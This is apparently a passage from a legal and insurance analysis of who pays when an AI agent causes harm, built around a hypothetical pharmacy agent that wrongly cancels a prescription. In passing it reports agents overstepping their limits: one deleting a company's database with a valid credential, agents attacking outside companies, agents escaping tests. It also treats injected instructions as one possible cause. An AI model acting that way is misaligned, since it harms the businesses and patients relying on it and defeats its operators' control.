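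The presumption for withheld evidence applies when a company refuses to hand over records, but a company that deletes everything after 30 days may have none left by the time a victim sues. Victims have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market (25 years for injuries slow to appear). The presumption for breaches of safety law may help when there is no log to disclose, since the recitals apply it to a product that lacks a logging function the law requires.

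The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. To the patient, an agent that cancels a valid prescription for no apparent reason looks similar. The vendor would reply that the agent, unlike the bottle, may have been following an instruction, perhaps one planted by an outsider. The recitals describe this presumption as applying where nobody disputes the defect, which favours the vendor. Jones Day reads Sweden's draft law as allowing the presumption even when the manufacturer disputes the malfunction, so the outcome may vary between countries.

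These three routes establish only a defect. Suppose the patient proves that the vendor's software sometimes confuses customers with the same surname. Wrongful cancellations are typical of that defect, so the court would also presume that it caused this one. In the pharmacy example, however, the patient does not know which defect to allege, so only the last route remains.

### Excessive difficulty

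The last presumption is the most clearly designed for AI. It applies only if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. The recitals' examples of complexity include machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could establish only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants must argue that the difficulty exists, but they need not prove it or explain which features of the system create it.

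The words "in particular" suggest that difficulties other than complexity also count. Deleted logs are an obvious candidate, although the recitals discuss only complexity and the vendor would argue that a missing file is a simple problem. The patient can usually cite both the missing logs and the model's complexity, because even a complete log might not explain the model's behaviour.

Courts may also disagree about whether the claimant must first request disclosure. According to Jones Day, Sweden's draft requires disclosure before the presumption applies, while Finland's treats an earlier request as helpful but optional.

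The claimant must then show that the defect or the causal link is likely, a term the directive does not define. According to the recitals, the usual standard of proof "often calls for a high degree of probability" and would leave too many victims without compensation. The new threshold must therefore be lower, at least in countries that usually require the court to be fully convinced, such as Germany.

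The meaning of "likely" is less clear in Ireland, where the ordinary standard of proof is already just above 50%. If "likely" also means more than 50%, an Irish claimant gains almost nothing. The recitals require the defect to be "a likely cause" of the damage, not the likely cause, which suggests a case can have several likely causes. Two rival explanations cannot both exceed 50%, so this wording supports a lower threshold. But people ordinarily use "likely" to mean more likely than not, and the lawmakers wrote that they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof.

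Sweden's lawmakers nevertheless interpret the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof, Jones Day reports. That goes too far if the patient has only a suspicion, because the patient still needs a plausible claim, an argument that proof is excessively difficult and enough evidence to make a defect likely. Once the patient has all that, the vendor must prove without the logs that its product was safe or that something else caused the injury. A vendor therefore has a reason to keep logs if it expects them to clear its product in most disputes, but it still does better by deleting them if it expects them to show a mistake, because a presumption is easier to rebut than a record of the mistake.

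### Comparison with *Sanofi Pasteur*

Victims could sometimes rely on circumstantial evidence under the old directive too. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), known as *Sanofi Pasteur*. A Frenchman, Mr W, was vaccinated against hepatitis B between late 1998 and mid-1999. He fell ill in August 1999, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis the following year. He and his family sued the manufacturer, but the Court of Appeal in Paris dismissed the claim because there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease.

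France's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice whether a judge could accept other evidence instead. The Court replied that a judge may infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even if medical research neither confirms nor rules out the link. Requiring medical certainty would have made some claims impossible. The Court thought three facts might be enough together: the illness began soon after the vaccination, neither Mr W nor his family had a history of it, and many other people had reportedly fallen ill after the same vaccine.

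An agent's failure could leave similar evidence. The vendor may have installed an update the day before the cancellation, the pharmacy's records may show no sign of an attack or a typing error, and other pharmacies may have complained of the same fault. Complaints are especially useful because they remain available when the log of a single session has been lost, and Article 9 now gives the patient a way to obtain them.

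The Court of Justice added that a defect must appear to be "the most plausible explanation" for the damage. It also required "a sufficiently high degree of probability" and left judges free to remain unconvinced, so the patient probably could not win against the developer with a 45% explanation just because the other two are less probable. The "most plausible explanation" requirement alone would allow that result, but the House of Lords rejected that kind of reasoning in the *Popi M* case.

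The 2017 *Sanofi Pasteur* ruling permits a judge to be persuaded by circumstantial evidence. Article 10 of the new directive goes further and requires the judge to apply a presumption once its conditions are met, even if the evidence would not have satisfied the usual standard. The Court of Justice had forbidden national lawmakers to make certain facts automatic proof of causation, because such a rule would have undermined the burden of proof in the old directive. EU lawmakers were free to change that burden, and they made every new presumption rebuttable. Member states still may not add stricter or milder presumptions.

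### The patient's claim against the vendor

Suppose the vendor in the pharmacy example first marketed its agent in January 2027, with the developer's model built in. Suppose also that a court would treat a model error or software fault that wrongly stops a patient's medicine as a defect. The second assumption favours the patient, because the public may not be entitled to expect an agent that never errs. But the public can reasonably expect an agent not to cancel medicine without a pharmacist's check, so the vendor would struggle to defend even a rare mistake.

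The patient has to show that the agent was defective, but not which part of it was. The 45% for the model and the 30% for the vendor's software therefore both count against the vendor, and blaming the model does not help it.

| Defendant | Chance that it answers for the cause | Ordinary proof, above 50% | Ordinary proof, full conviction | Excessive difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, with the model built in | 75% | Liable | Not liable | Liable unless it rebuts |
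| Model developer | 45% | Not liable | Not liable | Uncertain |
| Vendor, if the pharmacy chose the model | 30% | Not liable | Not liable | Doubtful |

In a country with a 50% standard of proof, the patient can win against the vendor with the component rule alone. In Germany the patient also needs the presumption, because a judge who sees a one-in-four chance of an attack is not fully convinced of a defect.

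The directive leaves open how strong a developer's rebuttal must be. A court might treat a 45% chance of a defect as likely and presume that the model was defective. If the developer only has to show that the model was more likely than not free of defects, the same expert evidence rebuts the presumption, because it implies a 55% chance that there was no defect. In Germany, that would not be enough, because a party normally rebuts a statutory presumption only by fully convincing the judge of the opposite. The presumption therefore helps claimants most in countries where the standard of proof is ordinarily highest.

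The developer, as the maker of a component, also has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. It could argue that its general-purpose model was safe enough for most tasks, and that the vendor made it dangerous by letting it cancel prescriptions without approval. The vendor remains liable to the patient whether or not this argument succeeds.

If the patient wins against both companies, they are jointly and severally liable for the whole €200,000. A contract cannot reduce what they owe the patient, so the caps that would protect Cursor and Railway have no effect. The vendor also cannot reduce the sum by showing that the pharmacy supervised the agent badly. The patient's own carelessness can reduce it, for instance if the patient ignored a message about the cancellation.

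The vendor can then seek to recover from the developer, but that claim depends on national law and their contract, including any liability cap. The vendor may also have to prove that the model erred, with only a 45% explanation and no presumption to help it. The directive therefore moves the loss from the patient to the company that assembled the agent, without establishing what caused the failure.

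### Whether an injected instruction reveals a defect

The remaining possibility, with a 25% chance, is an injected instruction. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when the damage results from both that act and a defect. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. If the agent was defective because it obeyed planted text too readily, the vendor is liable to the patient for the full damage in this case, as it is under the other two explanations, which account for the remaining 75%.

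But Article 13 applies only if the product was defective, and a successful attack does not prove that it was. A door lock is not defective just because an expert burglar can pick it. Courts must decide how much resistance to attack the public is entitled to expect, given the product's foreseeable use and any applicable cybersecurity rules. The vendor can argue that nobody knows how to make a language model immune to injected instructions, and that the law should not treat every agent on the market as defective.

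The patient can reply that planted instructions are foreseeable, because a pharmacy agent routinely reads messages from strangers. If the model cannot reliably resist such instructions, the vendor can limit the damage in other ways, such as requiring a pharmacist to approve each cancellation. The defect would then lie in the power the vendor gave the agent, not in the model's failure to detect the attack. This argument is strong for an agent that can stop someone's medicine, but weaker for one that can only sort incoming mail.

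Suppose experts think that reasonable safeguards would have stopped four out of five such attacks. Then 20 of the 25 percentage points assigned to an attacker reflect a defect, and the vendor would be liable in 95% of the possibilities. In the other 5%, the attack would have defeated even a reasonably safe agent, and the patient would bear the loss. The court cannot tell which of these happened, but a 95% probability is very likely enough to hold the vendor liable.

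Manufacturers have a "development risk" defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge of the time. It should rarely help against injected instructions, because that weakness is well known, and a known defect does not qualify even if experts cannot fix it. The defence might cover a truly new form of attack. Jones Day notes that Finland's draft omits the defence, while Sweden and Germany proposed to keep it, partly so that insurers can price the risk.

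A vendor that still controls the software also can't avoid liability by showing that the agent was safe when sold. It remains liable for defects that later updates introduce and for failing to supply a security update that the agent needed to stay safe, even though the directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates.

### Losses the directive does not cover

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, although someone who takes over their rights, such as an insurer that has paid an injured person's hospital bill, can also sue. PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, so neither could have claimed under it for its own losses, even if they had come later.

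The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) singles out the last of these in its advice to German app users. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, the manufacturer has to pay for recovering them, but it may owe nothing if the owner can restore them from a backup for free.

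Work data is excluded, even if the owner also uses it privately. This produces an odd result for a self-employed photographer whose agent damages a laptop and the files on it. The photographer can claim for the laptop, which can count as mixed-use property, but not for the more valuable files if they serve the business at all. Lawmakers excluded work data to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits, according to the recitals.

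The directive also excludes pure financial loss. It does not cover the loss when an agent books the wrong flights, pays a fraudster €5,000 or sells shares by mistake, because nobody is injured and no data is destroyed. It does not cover leaked data either, because the information still exists, although data protection law may provide compensation. These are among the mistakes one would most expect from agents that handle people's email and money. For such losses, the victim has to rely on contract or on a claim that somebody was at fault.

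### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in September 2022 to help with those claims. A paper from the Council of the EU describes the concern that AI's complexity and opacity can make fault very difficult or too expensive to prove. *EU AI Liability Directive*, which reprints the proposal's recitals, gives the purpose as providing victims of AI with the same level of protection as victims of other harm.

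The proposal covered deployers as well as manufacturers. A claimant would still have had to show that the deployer breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the AI's output caused the damage. The court would have presumed that the breach influenced the output if that was reasonably likely. For "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined in the EU AI Act, a court could also have ordered the deployer to disclose or preserve evidence, sometimes before the victim had sued. If the deployer disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty.

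Suppose the pharmacy had carelessly ignored the vendor's instructions and let the agent read unscreened email from strangers. That carelessness matters only if an injected instruction caused the cancellation, and the chance of that is 25%, so the patient loses under ordinary fault rules. Under the proposal, the patient would have had to argue that a 25% chance made it "reasonably likely" that the carelessness influenced the cancellation, and a court might well have rejected that argument. The power to order preservation of evidence could have helped more, if the patient had acted before the logs disappeared.

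The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it did not foresee agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Critics had also called the draft premature (heise online, *Schäden durch KI*, 2026).

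The summer's escapes from AI tests revived the argument over the withdrawal. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying everyone expects the manufacturer to pay if one explodes at home. She wants a new liability act that also covers the development and testing of models. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

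Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also repeated that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir that several members of parliament worry that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies run dangerous experiments.

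Both sides overlook part of the existing law. The new product liability rules already treat an agent that injures someone much like a charger that explodes, so the charger is a poor example of why a new act is needed. Nor does the AI Act do much to meet the demand for compensation, because it lets regulators impose duties and fines but gives victims no general claim for damages. The existing rules leave a gap for companies like Hugging Face, people who lose only money, and anyone harmed by a deployer's carelessness. The withdrawn proposal would have helped some of them prove causation, but they would still have needed a right to compensation under national law, which often does not exist for purely financial loss.

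Opponents' stronger argument is that lawmakers should wait for the first rulings before copying the new presumptions into fault law. No court has yet applied the presumptions, and a second set with different thresholds would complicate cases in which a victim sues a vendor and a deployer together. These are good reasons to wait, but weaker reasons to delay a duty to preserve evidence, because evidence that companies delete in the meantime cannot be recovered.

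### National laws and the states that are late

As of June 2026, only Hungary had adopted a law implementing the directive, and ten other states had published drafts, according to Jones Day. Germany has since adopted its own law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote in the federal parliament for 8 October, and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the act passed. Germany published it in the official gazette on 27 October. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), the German industry federation BDI had objected to the inclusion of software but welcomed the government's decision not to go beyond the EU's requirements.

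Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline. Januschewsky reports that the justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and that the public consultation ended on 12 November. By 4 December the government had not introduced a bill. He advises software makers to act as if the new law already applied, because Austria has little freedom to change its content.

Until Austria legislates, an injured patient there cannot count on the directive's presumptions in court. A directive binds member states, and the Court of Justice has held since *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a claimant cannot enforce one directly against a private company. The patient has to sue under Austria's existing act of 1988, which defines a product as a tangible movable thing. Judges must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, but they would have to stretch the definition to include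 a cloud-based agent and could not easily read in five new presumptions. Suing a German vendor would not help, because EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the victim lives if the product was on sale there.

The patient could instead sue the Austrian state. The Court of Justice held in *Francovich* (1991) that a state must compensate people for losses caused by its failure to implement a directive, and the Court has treated a complete failure to act by the deadline as a sufficiently serious breach. To show that the missing law caused the loss, the patient would have to persuade an Austrian court that the claim against the vendor would have succeeded under Article 10. The state, rather than the vendor, would then argue that 75% was not enough, or that the vendor could have rebutted the presumption with logs that no longer exist.

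## AI exclusions and cyber policies that assume an intruder

A court decides who owes the patient €200,000, but an insurer often pays it. Many American businesses carry a commercial general liability policy, which covers injuries and property damage they cause, as well as their legal defence. Many also have a cyber policy, which mainly covers hacks and data breaches. When nobody can establish why an agent failed, both insurers may refuse to pay. The general liability insurer may rely on a new exclusion for injuries connected with generative AI, which applies whatever the cause. The cyber insurer may owe nothing unless the policyholder proves that an outsider got in.

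### The ISO forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it made three optional exclusions available, and PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reprints them in full.

| Form | Insurance it modifies | What it removes if generative AI is involved |
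|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury means wrongs such as defamation. Products and completed operations insurance covers harm that a product causes after the customer has taken it away, or that work causes after it is finished. CG 40 47 therefore matters most to a deployer such as the pharmacy, and CG 35 08 to a vendor. A vendor with CG 35 08 in its policy would have to pay the patient itself, and a small vendor might not have €200,000.

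All three forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text and code. Verisk based this on definitions from government sources and insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", an association of insurance agents. Almost every current AI agent fits the definition because its model issues commands by writing text or code.

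ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, fits on one page and does not specify whose AI must be involved. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, noticed that the definitions do not separate a business's own tools from outside services. As worded, CG 40 47 could leave a restaurant uninsured when a supplier's agent mislabels an allergen, even if the restaurant itself uses no AI.

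### How close the connection must be

The exclusions apply to injury "arising out of" generative AI. According to Crawford's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026), courts read this phrase as requiring only a causal connection, not direct causation. In *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004), for example, the Supreme Court of Texas equated "arising out of" with but-for causation and contrasted it with "due to", which requires a closer link.

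By that standard, the exclusion applies to almost everything an agent does, since the agent cannot act without its model. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor. Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who uses AI only for a single estimate could lose cover for a later accident if the estimate contributed to it.

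The insurer therefore has a much easier task than the patient, because it only has to prove that a generative model was involved, while the patient may have to prove which company's component failed.

Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that courts have refused to apply such phrases to every remote connection, and have found cover where the injury could have occurred without the excluded conduct. That reasoning would protect a shop whose customer slips on a wet floor while reading an AI-written sign, but it might not protect a pharmacy whose agent cancelled the medicine.

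### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, errors and omissions insurance (which covers professional mistakes) and fiduciary liability insurance. It excludes any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in National Law Review, reprints the exclusion.

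Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. A credit-scoring model that generates no text would count, though it would probably fall outside ISO's definition. The exclusion also applies to human failings, such as inadequate staff training about AI and failure to notice that someone else's message came from an AI. One clause excludes claims over promises made by a chatbot, so Air Canada could not have used such a policy to compensate the passenger its chatbot misinformed.

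The word "alleged" matters most when missing logs make it unclear whether, for example, an agent or an employee cancelled a prescription. An insurer relying on CG 40 47 must show that generative AI was involved. An insurer with Berkley's wording could refuse coverage because the lawsuit alleges that the business used AI, even if it turns out that an employee cancelled the prescription.

Hunton thinks the definition may be "incapable of comprehension for all but the most sophisticated AI engineers". *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, asks whether even the insurer knows which automated systems such a definition covers. Hamilton, another insurer, limits its exclusion to generative AI but extends it to claims "in any way involving" the technology, according to Policyholder Pulse. Read literally, that wording applies even if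 the AI did not cause the loss.

### How many insurers use the exclusions

Insurers generally have to file a new form with state regulators before adding it to a standard policy. Filing allows an insurer to use the form but does not require it to. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may keep for its riskiest customers.

The largest published count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Rosanes reports that by 31 July 2026 the marketplace had found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force, up from none in mid-2025. The headline of Rosanes' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) overstates what the count shows, because it counts filing records rather than policies, and one insurer can file the same form in dozens of states. But the count also omits non-admitted insurers,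 which sell outside the standard filing system and may use such exclusions more often.

Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April, according to the same article. In November, Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) reported that more than 60 insurance groups had filed, though not all of them had implemented the exclusions. The number of policies that contain an exclusion is unknown. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but he is a co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover.

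Insuraviews found that about 40% of generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess insurance, which pays once a claim exceeds the limit of the main policy. A business owner may not think to check these policies. Suppose a business has $1 million of ordinary cover without an exclusion and $5 million of excess cover with one. If its agent causes a $3 million injury, the business has to pay $2 million itself.

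Insuraviews found that state regulators had approved just over 41% of the filings and rejected less than 1%, so most of the others were presumably still pending. Reasons for rejection included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

### Why a cyber policy may not pay

A cyber policy typically pays for ransoms, restoring systems, forensic investigations, lost business and legal costs. A defined event, such as a "security failure" or "unauthorized access", usually triggers coverage, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*. Its example is a company that gives an agent access to its network to find and repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. The damage resembles that of a hack, although no hacker was involved and the company had given the agent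 access to its network.

Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, calls this "the PocketOS problem", because the agent that deleted the company's database used a valid credential. PocketOS could argue that nobody had authorised the agent to use that credential for deletions. Some cyber policies support this argument because they cover the use of a system in an unauthorised manner as well as access by an unauthorised person. If the policy requires an unauthorised *person*, the insurer could cite the Ninth Circuit's conclusion in Amazon's case against Perplexity that an AI assistant is a tool, although the court was interpreting a criminal statute, not an insurance policy.

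Cyber policies can cover losses that no intruder caused. Insurance Journal notes that a typical policy covers human error, and Morgan Lewis cites Munich Re's finding that claims involving no malice, including those over flawed software, are becoming more significant. Some policies pay for an unplanned system failure whatever its cause. Such a policy might have covered PocketOS's lost business, but it would not cover a loss from an agent's single bad decision if every system kept running. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* describes that kind of loss as an operational error, which does not usually trigger a cyber policy.

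Insurers' security requirements have the same limitation. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence about AI risk to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She found that standard cyber precautions would not have helped in 329 of them (92%), according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Precautions such as software patches and two-step logins keep outsiders away, but they do not check whether an authorised agent has made a sensible decision. Her figure concerns prevention, so it does not show that 92% of the losses were uninsured. Kenneally also classified the incidents herself, and her business benefits from the conclusion.

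Even a proven attack may not be covered if the policy excludes attacks by certain parties, such as foreign governments.

### What cyber insurers said in August 2026

After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies, Reuters asked insurers what their policies would cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) published the answers:

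- **QBE** said that losses stay within a cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Serene Davis, its global head of cyber, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".
- **Beazley** said that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and that it was developing new coverage.
- **MSIG USA** said that insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.
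- **Marsh**, a broker, said that underwriters recognise the importance of a product that responds to these events.
- **Verisk** said that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for events in which one model or platform causes losses at many organisations.

QBE's assurance helps only if the agent's action leads to a conventional incident. A company whose agent leaks customer data could probably rely on it, but one whose agent orders 10,000 of the wrong part could not. Reuters also reported discussion of exclusions for cases in which an agent works as designed and makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event.

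Some insurers had also drafted lower limits for particular AI losses. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reported that these sublimits were roughly 10% of a policy's value for both QBE and Beazley, according to brokers and documents. QBE's own example was lower, with a $5 million policy paying about $250,000, or 5%, for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model to avoid paying for their own. Beazley's draft dealt with regulatory breaches, and the company said it had not added the wording to any active policy.

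Insurers argue that a sublimit confirms that AI losses are covered, which is true of LLMjacking up to the limit. But LLMjacking requires a criminal, so QBE's wording neither covers nor restricts a loss that an agent causes on its own. Brokers and policyholders' lawyers worry that insurers will later extend the low limits to other AI risks.

### Policies that cover AI expressly

Other insurers are adding AI cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that CFC and others have added express AI wording to cyber, professional liability and technology policies. According to Salangsang, leading cyber insurers now confirm that a security failure still counts as one when AI causes it. This does not solve the PocketOS problem, because cover still depends on a security failure.

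Separate AI policies cover more. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance for risks such as a model underperforming or inventing information. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) lists Swiss Re among Armilla's backers, so at least some large reinsurers will take on the risk. Testudo's policy covers bodily injury from "reliance on, or interaction with, AI-generated outputs", according to Big "I".

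Testudo's wording would suit the pharmacy, because all three explanations end with the agent issuing a wrong command. If a court treats that command as an output the pharmacy relied on, the pharmacy does not have to prove why the agent issued it. An insurance policy can therefore avoid the problem of tracing the cause if the output itself triggers coverage. Testudo planned to sell only to businesses that use other companies' AI, so the vendor and the developer would have to buy insurance elsewhere.

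Kenneally says the new policies are usually narrow and that their maximum payments can be low relative to the risk. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-licensed insurer that would restore the cover that the ISO exclusions take away from contractors. By contrast, businesses that earlier lost cover for hacking under general liability policies could already buy cyber insurance to replace it.

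### The pharmacy's two policies

Suppose the pharmacy is in the United States and a court orders it to pay the patient €200,000. It has a general liability policy with the CG 40 47 endorsement and a cyber policy that pays only if there was unauthorised access. It has also spent €50,000 investigating the failure and correcting its records.

Without CG 40 47, the general liability insurer would probably pay the €200,000, because the policy covers accidental injury and nobody would need to identify the cause. With the exclusion, the insurer has to prove that the injury arose out of generative AI. A model error clearly qualifies, and so does an injected instruction, because the planted text could do harm only if the model acted on it. The pharmacy's best argument would be that the vendor's software had a conventional bug, if ordinary code matched the wrong patient record before the model received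 any input. The insurer would reply that the agent is a single "system" and that its model still issued the cancellation.

Even if the pharmacy won that argument, it could still lose the claim. The chance of either a model error or an injected instruction is 45% + 25% = 70%, which is enough for the insurer to prove that its exclusion applies without showing which one occurred.

The pharmacy has to prove that the cyber policy was triggered, and only an injected instruction could have triggered it. With a 25% probability that this happened, the claim fails. Even if the pharmacy could prove the attack, the insurer could object that the outsider only sent a message and never gained access to anything. The policy would also be unlikely to cover the patient's damages. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* lists bodily injury among the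 losses that existing policies of this kind typically exclude.

| Cause of the cancellation | General liability insurer (€200,000) | Cyber insurer (€50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Vendor's software | Disputed | Does not pay |
| Injected instruction | Does not pay | May pay |
| Unknown | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The pharmacy has paid for two policies and still bears the whole €250,000. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, asks whether bodily injury caused by AI falls under general liability or cyber insurance. In this pharmacy's case, neither policy covers the injury. A real pharmacy would probably also have professional liability insurance, which might pay unless it contained an exclusion like Berkley's.

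A log could change the result, because proof of an injected instruction might be worth €50,000 to the pharmacy and proof of a conventional bug €200,000. For this reason, Morgan Lewis advises companies to preserve records of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. But proof of a model error would gain the pharmacy nothing from either insurer, and the pharmacy can't know in advance which cause the log will show.

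### When two causes combine

So far, only one of the three explanations could be true. Now suppose the agent cancels the prescription, the patient phones to ask about it, and an employee carelessly answers that the doctor has stopped the medicine. The cancellation and the employee's answer would each have been dangerous alone, and together they caused the injury. The policy covers the employee's carelessness but excludes the agent's mistake.

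In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol to make it fire more easily. While he was driving over rough ground to hunt rabbits, the gun went off and paralysed a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries "arising out of" the use of a car. The Supreme Court of California held that the insurer still had to pay, because the altered trigger was an independent cause that the policy covered. Under that ruling, the pharmacy's insurer would probably owe the full €200,000.

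English courts tend to reach the opposite result. In *Wayne Tank v Employers Liability* (1974), a factory burned down after a supplier installed unsuitable plastic pipe and someone switched the equipment on and left it unattended overnight. The Court of Appeal reasoned that an insurer does not have to pay if two causes are equally effective and the policy excludes one of them. On that reasoning, the pharmacy's insurer would owe it nothing.

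An insurer can also specify in the policy how to treat a loss with several causes. American property insurance often contains an anti-concurrent-causation clause, which rules out coverage for a loss if an excluded cause contributed to it, even if a covered cause did too. After Hurricane Katrina, a federal appeals court enforced such a clause in *Leonard v. Nationwide* (2007), so a family whose policy covered wind but not flooding could not recover for damage the two had caused together. Some states, including Washington, limit these clauses when the policy covers the main cause of the loss.

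The three ISO forms contain no clause of this kind. ISO uses one in its standard property insurance, so a policyholder can argue that ISO would have included one in these forms if it had meant to exclude every loss to which AI contributed. The argument is good for a pharmacy whose employee was careless on the phone. It is weaker if the employee's only mistake was to approve the agent's cancellation without checking it, because that mistake is not independent of the AI.

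These rules apply to causes that worked together, so they do not help when the evidence leaves several explanations open. They can still help the pharmacy before trial. Policyholder Pulse explains that an American liability insurer generally has to defend an entire lawsuit if any part of it is potentially covered. If the patient sues over both the agent and the phone call, the insurer may have to pay the pharmacy's lawyers even if it never pays the patient.

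### Insurers' reasons and policyholders' replies

Insurers set prices using past losses, and agents have little loss history. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this a genuine underwriting problem, made worse because one faulty AI system can turn a single error into thousands of identical claims. The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave thin audit trails and do not behave the same way each time. Insurers that cannot find out why a loss happened will struggle to estimate how likely another is.

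Simultaneous losses, which also help to explain vendors' liability caps, force an insurer to keep far more money in reserve. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a €200,000 loss. It should expect 100 claims, or €20 million, in an average year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 claims.

The insurer will almost never receive more than 130 claims in a year, so €26 million is enough for nearly any year. But if all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €2 billion in the other. The average is still €20 million a year, but the insurer would need about 77 times as much money available. Real losses would fall somewhere between these extremes. Salangsang recounts that an executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times the industry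 could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

This justifies limiting what an insurer pays for any one failure of a shared model. It is a much weaker justification for CG 40 47, which excludes an isolated injury to one patient as completely as 10,000 injuries on the same day. Lam defends exclusions by arguing that underwriters who can't exclude a risk might refuse the customer altogether. That is a fair point about a new and unpredictable risk, but a higher premium or a sublimit would also keep the customer insured, and would leave the pharmacy with some cover.

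Policyholders reply first that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. In *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), Jones Day expects this to help businesses whose use of AI was incidental. It would help less with an agent built on a language model, which fits ISO's definition under any sensible reading. The pharmacy could use this rule to argue that the vendor's ordinary code is not part of a "learning system", but the insurer would still have its 70% from the other explanations.

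They also argue that an exclusion cannot take away nearly everything a policy promises. This argument should grow stronger as businesses use AI for more of their work, because almost any accident could then have some connection to it. It is already plausible for a company whose only product is an agent. The pharmacy would struggle to make it today, because its policy still covers injuries to customers who trip over a step or are hit by a falling shelf.

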